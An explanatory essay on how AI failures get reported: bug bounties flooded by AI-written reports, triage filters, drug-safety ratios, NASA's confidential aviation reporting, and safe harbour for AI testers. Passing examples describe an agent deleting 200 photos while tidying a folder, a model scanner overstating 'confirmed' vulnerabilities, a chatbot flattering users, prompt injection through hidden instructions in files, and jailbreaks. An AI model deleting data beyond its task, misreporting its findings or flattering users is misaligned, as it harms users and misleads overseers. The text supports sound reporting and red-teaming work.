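In a report about an AI agent, the most useful attachment would be the record of the agent's actions. A user could write "I asked it to tidy this folder and it deleted 200 pictures", and the product could attach the original request, the commands the agent ran and the permissions it had at the time. Many people wouldn't know where to find these records or which ones mattered.

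The model version and the time reveal little about the user, so a company could reasonably attach them to a report after a simple notice. Attaching the conversation requires much clearer consent, because someone who reports bad medical advice may have told the chatbot about an illness, named relatives or uploaded a doctor's letter. Before sending anything, the product should show the user what the report will include and who will read it, and let them remove parts of it.

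However, removing private details can make a report less useful. If a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose because it misread the user's medical history, engineers may not be able to reproduce the mistake without that history. The product could warn users about this and let them decide whether to remove the details.

Sharing the conversation outside the company should require separate permission. A user may be willing to let OpenAI's engineers read about their illness but not want it in a public database. FLARE-AI's design partly addresses this by scanning free text for personal information and giving incident databases only public information, while developers receive the full technical details.

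Developers who advised on FLARE-AI asked for a link or code that identifies the session, so that users would not have to copy the conversation into a report. The developer could use it to find the conversation in its own records, and it would be of little use to anyone else. It would work only if the developer still had those records, so someone who had deleted the chat would need to supply their own copy.

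Reports can also include evidence that people produce as they work. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collects clinicians' feedback on an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes of medical appointments. Each report contains the clinician's comments, the AI's draft and the history of edits. The edits show exactly what the clinician thought was wrong, so the clinician doesn't have to describe every mistake after correcting it.

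A button under each answer doesn't suit every problem. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a chatbot has been telling someone's partner for two weeks that they are a "chosen one". The person reporting this may have no access to the conversations, and there may be no single answer to flag. Someone whose website was damaged by another person's agent faces the same difficulties. Companies therefore need a form that people can find and complete without an account, even if most reports come through the product.

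### Europe's case against Meta

Regulators can press companies to simplify their reporting tools, as the European Union is doing with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to provide an easy way to report illegal content. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary conclusion that neither Facebook nor Instagram did so. The Commission criticized "unnecessary steps and additional demands on users" and dark patterns, or deceptive interface designs, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. Such findings are the last step before a possible penalty, according to heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*.

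According to EU DisinfoLab (2026), Meta's tool first offered users a long list of categories such as hate speech, harassment and bullying. Many posts in those categories are illegal, but choosing any of them produced only a complaint that the post broke Meta's own rules, so a user could file the wrong kind of report and never learn it. To report illegal content, the user had to scroll down to another option and fill in a form that required extensive information about the legal violation.

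On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will be able to reach the reporting tool within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. Meta will also fill in the name and the post's web address for signed-in users. Users will choose from common categories such as fraud, so they won't have to explain which law the post breaks.

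Meta will also separate reports of illegal content from complaints about its own rules, and remove language that the Commission considered emotionally manipulative, including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting. These prompts add no fields to the form and hardly any time, but they may frighten people out of reporting. In the earlier model of the decision to report, they raise the perceived chance of a penalty.

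Even if few users gave up at each click, the losses could add up over such a long process. If 5% gave up at every click, 90% would get through two clicks, 57% through 11 and 36% through 20. The true dropout rate is unknown, and people who have already clicked ten times may be unusually determined to finish.

The best available evidence on redesigning such a process is Bejar's recollection that far more young teenagers finished Facebook's reporting questions after a redesign. His team changed the questions, so the result doesn't show what removing clicks alone would achieve.

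Meta's commitments cover illegal content on two social networks, so they don't oblige AI companies to simplify their own forms. But Meta could measure how a much shorter process affects reporting by a very large number of people if it introduced the new tool to randomly chosen groups of users at different times within the four months. It could then compare how many people in each group started a report, how many finished, and how many of their reports turned out to be justified. It would need to check whether reports were justified because a two-click process will probably also attract weak reports from people who would never have bothered to click 20 times.

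## How can a reporting system cope with many weak or false reports?

Anything that makes reporting easier or better paid will also bring in more reports that lead nowhere, which staff still have to read. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports, 5% of them are valid, and its staff spend half an hour on each report. They work 500 hours to find 50 real problems, or 10 hours per problem. The company then shortens its form and raises its reward, and it receives 10,000 reports, of which 1% are valid. Its staff would now need 5,000 hours to find 100 problems, or 50 hours per problem.

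The company now receives twice as many valid reports, but the extra 9,000 reports contain only 50 valid ones, which take an average of 90 hours each to find. If the company still has only 500 hours of staff time, its staff can read a tenth of the reports and will find about 10 real problems, instead of the 50 they found before.

When reports take less effort to send, the share that are valid tends to fall, because reports with little chance of acceptance become worth sending. In the earlier model of the decision to report, someone who cares only about money will send any report whose chance of acceptance is greater than the cost of sending it divided by the reward. If a report takes 10 minutes, worth 5 dollars, and the reward is 250 dollars, the chance must be above 2%. If an AI tool cuts the work to one minute, it only has to be above 0.2%. A report with a one in 400 chance of acceptance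 is then worth sending, although the company would spend 200 hours on such reports for each valid one.

Bug bounty programmes received many weak or false reports before AI tools spread. In their study of Google's bounty rewards, Wang and colleagues note that most reports to the company's programmes did not lead to a bug.

### What happened to curl

The best-documented case of overload is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports for years. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he wrote that a team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week in September 2025. Assessing each one took hours to several days and usually involved several people.

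Many of these reports were "AI slop", polished descriptions of flaws that didn't exist. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) gives a typical example, which blames a function that isn't in curl and includes an invented record of a crash. Early in 2026 Stenberg estimated that slop made up 30% to 70% of submissions, though the exact rate was hard to assess.

The Linux news site LWN describes several remedies that Stenberg tried. He added a question about AI use to the form, but after the first few reports hardly anyone answered it honestly. Banning people who used AI didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. The project closed its bounty on 1 February 2026.

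In March curl started accepting reports through HackerOne again, apparently without paying for them. The number of reports kept growing, but they were much better, and slop was no longer a problem. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024.

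The end of the bounty may have driven away people who were gambling on a reward, but better AI tools probably explain more of the improvement. When Stenberg asked other open-source projects, people from more than 20, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend, and those projects can't all have ended a bounty that winter.

The team's work didn't get easier as reports improved, because a detailed and technically correct report takes longer to assess than one about an invented function, which an expert can often dismiss quickly. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says that he was spending almost every day on them and that his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. For about a week in October, around 10 reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg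 (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, enough to keep five people busy full time if each report took four hours.

Filtering out false reports can't solve this problem, because most of the reports describe something real. Since 26 October, the curl project has instead asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws on its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. He concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws, and that each report will take as much work as before.

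### GitHub and Google

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, lets people report flaws privately to the projects it hosts. These reports rose from about 550 a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026).

GitHub also runs a bounty for flaws in its own products, and its queue of reports was growing too. In spring 2026 GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of harm with each report. It welcomed the use of AI but told people to check a tool's output before submitting it. A report that leads to a small fix without showing a significant security risk now earns merchandise instead of money.

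In July, GitHub (2026) split its bug bounty programme in two. An invited group of proven researchers gets faster replies and at least 30,000 dollars for a critical flaw, while the public programme pays 10,000. For a low-severity flaw, invited researchers get 1,000 dollars and the public gets 250. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), public rewards fell by at least half at every level of severity. Halving a reward doubles the chance of success a report needs to be worth sending, so the cut should discourage reports that are unlikely to succeed. But it also halves, or more than halves, the reward for an ordinary user who finds a real flaw.

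In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) attributes the decision to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed reviewers. Google had warned in March about invented bugs and trivial findings (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause should last until the end of the year, with an update due in early 2027 (BriefTea, *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*).

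Google was still complaining about invalid reports months after they had almost disappeared at curl. Rewards could explain part of the difference, since Google's programme still paid them and curl's apparently didn't. Google and curl may also define invalid reports differently. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of curl's reports described an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability. The maintainers of curl find such reports useful, but a bounty programme that pays only for vulnerabilities would reject them.

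### Real flaws found by machines

A project that refused all machine-written reports would miss real flaws. Over eight to ten months, AI tools from several companies led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more for published vulnerabilities. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and argues that ignoring them would leave curl's users exposed.

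Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, mentions that Anthropic later found a high-severity flaw in curl. As of May, the most recent flaw of that severity dated from October 2023. The discovery encouraged the project to join OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software with AI. The service sends reports without human review, but only to projects that opt in, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*.

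On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities found by a scanner in one delivery. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the curl team judged five (11%) to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last report was completely wrong because its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. The scanner was therefore good at finding mistakes in the code but poor at identifying which ones affected security.

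The 41 real problems still took a lot of work. Stenberg spent several days filing the reports, and 11 of the bugs remained unfixed almost two weeks after the reports arrived. He may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial. A recipient who has opted in can leave, although opting in doesn't make a report quicker to assess.

Senders can also check their findings before reporting them. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked private reports for six projects, an average of fewer than 17 per project (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

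Stenberg observes that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever met, whereas people usually report something that went wrong while they were using the software. A user's report, even a clumsy one, is therefore evidence that the failure happens in practice, which a scanner's polished report may not be. A company that judged reports by how professional they looked would wrongly give more weight to the scanner's.

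### What the filters keep out

Most filters ask the sender for something that a careless sender lacks. Unfortunately, incidental reporters often lack it too.

| Filter | What the sender needs | Weakness | Effect on an incidental reporter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation score | A record of valid reports | People can open new accounts | Small, if newcomers get a few attempts |
| Invited tier | Several good finds, or one critical one | Misses talented newcomers | Shuts out almost all of them |
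| Deposit | Money to risk on each report | Deters honest people who are unsure | Severe, especially if there is no reward |
| Proof | A demonstration that works | AI tools make demonstrations cheap | Severe, if the failure doesn't recur |
| Limit on open reports | Patience | People can open new accounts | Almost none |
| Automated triage | Nothing | The filter may reject unusual reports | Depends on how it treats plain, incomplete accounts |

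GitHub's public programme uses HackerOne's "signal", a score based on how a person's earlier reports turned out. Newcomers without a good enough score can submit up to four reports. This suits someone with a single failure to report, if they are willing to open an account on a site for security researchers. But a spammer who keeps opening new accounts gets four more attempts with each one.

The invited tier is much harder for an ordinary user to enter. GitHub requires one critical-severity finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Someone who finds one medium-severity flaw gets 2,000 dollars from the public programme, while an invited researcher would get 7,500 for the same flaw. This is a reasonable way to reward professionals, as long as a company keeps its public channel open.

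Demonstrating a problem used to require skill and patience, so a demonstration showed that the sender was serious. Stenberg says that producing one now takes "just a prompt or two". A demonstration is still useful because staff or a computer can run it to check whether it works. But the user whose AI agent deleted 200 photographs can't make the agent do it again, so a strict rule requiring one would exclude that report, however serious the failure was.

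GitHub's rules exclude some AI failures even when the person reporting them can prove them. If someone asks an AI tool to analyse a file that contains hidden instructions, GitHub generally holds the user responsible for the outcome, because the user chose to trust the file. If the same rule were applied to AI agents in general, it would exclude many of the prompt injections that OpenAI and Google pay people to report.

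Limiting how many reports each person can have open is easier on ordinary users. The curl project now lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at a time, whether or not they used AI. A similar limit on reports to a company would make someone with 50 machine-written reports choose the best two, but wouldn't affect someone with only one.

Automated triage could save the most time. Suppose a program screens the 10,000 reports in the opening example, keeps 90% of the 100 valid ones and rejects 90% of the rest. Staff would spend 540 hours reading the remaining 1,080 reports, or six hours per valid report instead of 50. The program would also reject 10 valid reports.

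The 10 valid reports the program had wrongly rejected would be among 8,920 rejected reports, so staff would have to read about 890 to find one. It would take less staff time to test the program on old reports already known to be valid, including some written by ordinary users. If the program rejected ordinary users' reports more often than professionals' reports, the company could correct it.

A program can recognise duplicate reports, which have become common at curl because many people run the same tools, and can check whether a report's demonstration works. Judging a report's importance is harder for current AI. When Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl in May, its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the maintainers agreed with only one.

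### Making senders check first

Another approach is to give people a reason to check their own reports. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, built an economic model of the choice of whether to check. They argue that invalid reports result partly from misaligned incentives. The bug hunter does the work of checking a possible flaw, while much of the benefit goes to the company, which has fewer bad reports to read.

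An invented example, simpler than their model, shows the conflict. A tool gives a hunter a list of possible flaws, each with a 5% chance of being real, and the company pays 250 dollars for each real one. Checking a possible flaw takes 5 dollars' worth of the hunter's time, and submitting it takes 50 cents' worth. A hunter who submits everything unchecked nets an average of 12 dollars per possible flaw, while one who checks first and submits only the real flaws nets about 7.50 dollars. So the hunter doesn't check, even though 10 minutes of checking would save the company half an hour whenever the flaw wasn't real.

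If the hunter had to leave a $5 deposit and lost it whenever a report was invalid, submitting everything would earn only $7.25 per possible flaw, so checking first would be more profitable. The deposit would also stop people who can't check from submitting reports with less than about a 2% chance of success.

Laszka and colleagues compare existing ways of encouraging bug hunters to check their reports and propose a new one, which lets each hunter choose how much checking to do. Some hunters can check a flaw more easily than others, so a rule that demands the same accuracy from everyone may require too much checking from some and too little from others. A price on invalid reports lets each hunter decide when another check is worth the time.

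This reasoning holds only if the sender can check the report. Someone who has received one alarming answer from a chatbot usually can't find out how often it happens or whether the developer already knows. If the channel offered no reward and 5% of reports succeeded, a 5-dollar deposit would cost that person 4.75 dollars on average, and most people would keep quiet. If deposits are used at all, they should therefore be limited to paid programmes for professionals. None of the programmes described above appears to use them.

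### Reading weak reports together

A report that proves nothing alone may still be useful as one of many, but filters accept or reject each report separately. If 40 people report that an agent deleted their files, engineers have good reason to investigate even if none of them can reproduce the problem.

Dai and colleagues call this approach aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences of it, and an organisation analyses the reports together as they arrive and acts when it finds certain patterns. That organisation could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. Bug bounties don't qualify because they usually deal with reports one by one, and news-based incident databases don't qualify because they cover many systems and collect events instead of individual experiences. Dai and colleagues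 know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

The clearest model is the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Its analysts look for illnesses that appear unusually often after a particular vaccine and then investigate, rather than trying to establish whether a vaccine caused each reported illness. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had broken the reports down by demographic group from the start.

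The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint system is designed mainly to get each customer an answer from the bank. Academics have found troubling patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. They attribute this to the system's design, because the data could have supported such action.

Two non-government projects show what outsiders can do with many small reports. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla's browser extension RegretsReporter collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube's own recommendations were disproportionately responsible for these videos, and people who didn't speak English had the worst experience. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. FairFare collects pay data from ride-hailing drivers, and its statistics have helped drivers to organise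 and have influenced legislation.

These projects gathered data on questions their organisers had already chosen. An open-ended system could also reveal problems nobody had thought to ask about. For example, if the hospital system that collects clinicians' comments on an AI scribe showed a pattern of errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital could warn its staff and tell the developer.

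ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 is the obvious example of a problem a developer could catch this way, though it became public without any such system. Subtler changes may also be detectable. In a separate analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, Dai and other colleagues found that posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o appeared in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed the increase almost immediately, but the posts can't show how common such use was among all users.

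False reports can still be a problem when reports are analysed together. People may try to manipulate the results, for example by flooding the system with false reports, as they do with bad reviews of a product. Too few people may take part, and a developer may ignore or hide what it finds. Outside organisations can publish the results, but they know less about the system and often struggle to fund the work. UberCheats, a browser extension that audited Uber, no longer exists.

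### A ratio from drug safety

Drug-safety analysts use a simple method called the proportional reporting ratio to find patterns in large collections of unproven reports. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share of all other drugs' reports that mention it. The same calculation works for AI models. For example, an incident database might have received 200 reports about Model X and 2,000 about other models.

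| | Dangerous medical advice | All other problems | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model X | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| Other models | c = 100 | d = 1,900 | 2,000 |

The ratio is

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/200) / (100/2,000) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

Medical advice makes up four times as large a share of the reports about Model X as of the reports about other models. This comparison requires only the model and the type of problem from each report, and a computer could sort most reports on that basis. Staff could then read the 40 reports about Model X's medical advice in 20 hours, at half an hour each, while reading the whole collection would take 1,100 hours.

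A great advantage of the ratio is that uniform under-reporting doesn't change it. If people report only one failure in ten, whatever the model and the problem, the true numbers are 400 of 2,000 for Model X and 1,000 of 20,000 for the others, and the ratio is still 4. It also stays the same if Model X's users are twice as willing as other people to report each kind of problem.

Under-reporting makes the ratio less certain. With the numbers in the table, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.9 to 5.6. If only a tenth as many people had reported, the counts would be 4 of 20 reports for Model X and 10 of 200 for the others. The ratio would still be 4, but the interval would widen to about 1.4 to 11.6.

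A burst of publicity is more dangerous because it affects one model and one problem. Suppose medical advice originally made up 10 of Model X's 200 reports, the same 5% share as for other models, so the ratio was 1. A newspaper then runs a story about Model X's medical advice, and four times as many users report that problem. Medical advice now makes up 40 of the model's 230 reports, and the ratio rises to about 3.5 although the model hasn't changed. An organised campaign of false reports could have the same effect.

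Publicity can also hide a real problem. If a scandal about flattery brought in 800 more reports about Model X, the 40 medical-advice reports in the table would be 4% of all reports about the model instead of 20%. The ratio would fall from 4 to 0.8, and medical advice would look like less of a problem for Model X than for its rivals.

Analysts can partly protect themselves by recording when each failure happened as well as when the report arrived. If the ratio was already high for failures that people reported before the story appeared, publicity can't be the cause. They can also recalculate the ratio without the reports about the scandal, which would bring it back to 4 in the flattery example.

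Even without publicity, a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that Model X gives dangerous medical advice four times as often. If its developer fixed many of the other problems and the 160 reports about them fell to 60, the ratio would rise to 8 without any change in the medical advice. Simple counts of reports are no better because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, they mix together how willing people are to report, how much they use a system, and how often it causes harm per use. A developer that knows how many medical conversations each model has had can separate the amount of use from the rate of harm, but people running an outside database usually can't.

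Analysts who check many combinations will also find some high ratios by chance. With 50 models and 100 types of problem, there are 5,000 ratios, so a test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time would produce about 50 false alarms in each round. Checking again every week adds more. In earlier work on fairness, Dai and colleagues used a sequential test, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm even when analysts keep checking as reports arrive. Each remaining alarm is a reason for the developer to read the model's conversations and find out whether the advice is dangerous.

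## Do legal protection, confidentiality and public reporting channels bring more reports?

Analysts can find patterns in weak reports only if people send them, and some people stay silent because a report could get them punished. American aviation has long experience with this problem. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

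The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme the following spring. It promised not to discipline people who reported incidents promptly, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and recklessness, but the programme failed. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), pilots and other aviation workers distrusted the FAA, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for an earlier study of near collisions. The FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences.

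The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA does research on aviation safety but has no power to punish pilots. The FAA had recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to a statement quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976 and is still running.

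### What NASA does with a name

The top of the ASRS form is a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts read the report and may telephone the reporter if something is unclear. They then delete everything that could identify the people involved, stamp the strip with the date and return it to the reporter. NASA keeps no copy of the strip, so the reporter has the only proof that they wrote the report.

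The FAA has promised not to ask who wrote a report unless it concerns a crime or an accident. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the names still attached, and the FAA learns of both. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management.

The system is confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows who the reporter is for a few days, which gives analysts time to ask questions. In the late 1970s, analysts wanted to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. Fully anonymous reports make follow-up difficult or impossible, as Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a study of reporting in nine industries. They add that some people fear being identified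 even when a system is anonymous.

### Protection from penalties

Reporters get two kinds of protection, which Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, distinguishes by their legal names. "Use immunity" means that the FAA can't use the report against anyone. "Transactional immunity" means that the FAA won't punish the reporter for the incident, even if it learns of the incident from somebody else. This second protection has four conditions:

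- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified.
- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and a controller tells the FAA. The FAA can investigate and record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot produces the stamped strip from their report and meets the other conditions. If the pilot strays again three years later and files another report, the FAA still can't use that report, but it can impose a penalty because the earlier finding is less than five years old.

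The original waiver was more generous, protecting everyone involved in an incident from punishment if any one of them reported it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver, arguing that it let people escape punishment for violations that others had witnessed. Over two years, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had been unable to take another 116 because of the waiver. Bond also complained that an airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation.

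John Burton, the congressman who chaired the committee overseeing the FAA, replied that the FAA was itself responsible for much of this. In more than a quarter of the blocked cases, it hadn't asked NASA about a report within the 45 days allowed. In another 40%, Burton found deficiencies in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The two sides compromised by keeping the waiver, but it now covers only people who send in a report themselves.

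That change may have reduced free-riding, because a co-pilot could no longer leave the report to the captain and still be protected. Each pilot now needs their own stamped strip, so Eisenbraun expected NASA to receive more reports about each incident.

### How much did protection contribute?

The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. The system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, and more than 5,000 a year by the end of the decade, although its designers had expected 2,000. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* gives a later annual total of 32,000, and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives 106,087 for 2023.

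The waiver of penalties can't explain the tenfold jump by itself, because the FAA's failed programme had offered one too. This time, NASA received the reports and removed the names. The FAA had also persuaded the main pilots' and controllers' organisations to recommend the system to their members. These changes happened at about the same time, so it's impossible to say how much each contributed.

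An older FAA scheme suggests that the waiver can matter a great deal. From 1968 the FAA collected reports of near collisions and promised immunity. When it withdrew the promise after about a year, reports fell so sharply that it eventually abandoned the scheme. But those reports went straight to the FAA, so people who lost their immunity had little other protection. Reynard, who directed ASRS, thought that a successful system might be launched without a waiver of penalties, but not without a guarantee that nobody could use the reports for punishment. The failure of 1975 supports his view, although the director of a NASA system might be expected to emphasise NASA's role.

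Protection poorly explains the growth in reports since 1979. The waiver became narrower that year, yet the annual number of reports has since risen about twentyfold. Air traffic has grown, and people can now file online in a few minutes. Some reports arrive automatically from other programmes. Of the 25,293 reports that controllers contributed from 2001 to 2011, 68% came through a separate programme for controllers, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded many flights, the total number of reports fell by 39% from 2019, although the protections had not changed.

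Many reporters also had nothing to be punished for. Eisenbraun cites figures from 1978 showing that only about 3% of reports concerned FAA enforcement. The waiver may have encouraged more people than that, since pilots who aren't sure whether they broke a rule may report as insurance. The airline with the blank forms evidently saw reporting that way.

NASA also gives people reason to think that reporting is worthwhile. In Reynard's time, it replied within days with a letter of thanks, two new forms and its safety newsletter. Reynard believed that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. One night in the 1970s, a controller cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet near Las Vegas, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA had now received two such reports, so it told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

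Similar protections worked much less well on the railways. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting close calls on trains, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined it, and that some of these left because they thought it was ineffective. Railways vary in size, so the share of workers covered could be much higher than the 3% of companies that joined. Still, the rail system depends on companies taking part, whereas a pilot can report to NASA without their airline's approval.

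### When the recipient can close your account

Like the FAA in 1975, an AI company that receives reports from users can punish the people who send them. Suppose someone idly asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous gas, expecting a refusal, and gets detailed instructions. The developer would want to know. But the report would have to include a question that may violate the company's rules, so the user may reasonably fear losing the account.

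More than 70% of the reports ASRS had received by the mid-1990s involved human errors, which reporters often admitted were their own. AI companies are unlikely to get such frank reports from users who think an admission could lead to a ban. They could adapt the FAA's rule by promising not to penalise users who break the company's rules inadvertently, or out of brief curiosity, and report the result within 10 days.

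Most people who see a bad answer have broken no rule, and neither has the user whose AI agent deleted 200 photographs, so this promise would make little difference to them. Even among health professionals, only a minority gave fear of a lawsuit as a reason for not reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports, but people often overestimate what they would do under better conditions.

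Professional testers have more to fear, since terms of service often forbid automated queries and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), for example, Marcus and Southen report that Midjourney banned Southen's account after Southen, a film artist, showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney then banned a second account that Southen had opened to continue the tests.

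Testers may also worry about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. That policy covers the search for security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for bias or dangerous medical advice. It also doesn't stop a company from suing.

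Secrecy agreements can also discourage reporting. A researcher who wants to publish may decline to join the invitation-only jailbreak programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. One who joins may need permission before warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

### Safe harbour for AI testers

A safe harbour is a promise that people who test and report in good faith won't be punished for it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one). The technical promise matters because a ban can end a research project immediately, without a lawsuit.

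*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) combines safe harbour with standard flaw reports and rules of engagement for researchers. Such rules typically require testers to avoid harming real users, leave other people's data alone and give the developer time to act before publishing their findings. Only testers who follow them get the protection. The paper also recommends that disclosure programmes accept a broad range of flaws, because a safe harbour is of little use to someone whose findings fall outside its scope.

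The main weakness of companies' promises so far is their narrow scope. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have promised not to take legal action against people who follow their rules when looking for security flaws. But Anthropic's disclosure policy gives no clear protection to someone who tests for harmful advice, because it excludes content problems. OpenAI's promise should extend to the agent failures that its safety bounty covers, though not to general jailbreaks.

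HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to exempt it from conflicting terms of service. This addresses the problem of scope more directly, but only at those companies.

Akgul and colleagues' survey showed that bug hunters value legal safe harbour quite highly, but apparently no one has published a measurement of how many more AI reports it produces. A company could find out by extending safe harbour to a new category of flaw and comparing the number of reports in that category with the numbers in the others.

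### Could protection shelter misuse?

Developers worry that someone who wants instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher if caught, a concern similar to Bond's complaint about the blank forms. A tester and a criminal may look identical in the company's logs, since both send the same forbidden questions and keep trying after a refusal.

The FAA's conditions solve only part of this problem. They exclude deliberate violations, which works for pilots, but a researcher who breaks a model's safeguards always does so deliberately. Researchers therefore need permission beforehand, while a company can forgive a casual user's isolated lapse afterwards.

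A company could have researchers register before testing the most dangerous topics, or let a university vouch for them. Registration makes it much harder for someone to invent a research project after being caught, but it excludes people without connections and gives the company some control over who examines its products. Registration seems reasonable for research on weapons but excessive for research on bias or bad medical advice, where someone posing as a researcher would gain little from the protection.

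The company can also keep its other defences, such as automatically blocking dangerous answers for every user and closing the accounts of people who use an answer to cause harm. Safe harbour for testing and reporting needn't protect someone who sells a working jailbreak, just as filing a safety report with NASA doesn't protect a pilot who was smuggling.

For ordinary users, an outside body could also do what NASA does for pilots. It would receive the report, remove the user's name, pass the rest to the developer and give the user a dated receipt. The user would need to show the receipt only if the developer later tried to ban them for the conversation they reported. The developer would have to agree to this, because only the developer can promise not to close an account.

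### What the law offers an ordinary user

Few AI laws give the public a way to report problems, but China adopted one early. Wei and Heim note that an August 2023 regulation there requires generative AI companies to provide channels for users to report problems. It also requires them to handle complaints promptly and tell people the outcome, a commitment that many voluntary channels elsewhere lack.

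California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for reports from AI developers and the public. The channel is only for "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. These include a death or injury caused by the theft of a model or by loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe substantially more likely.

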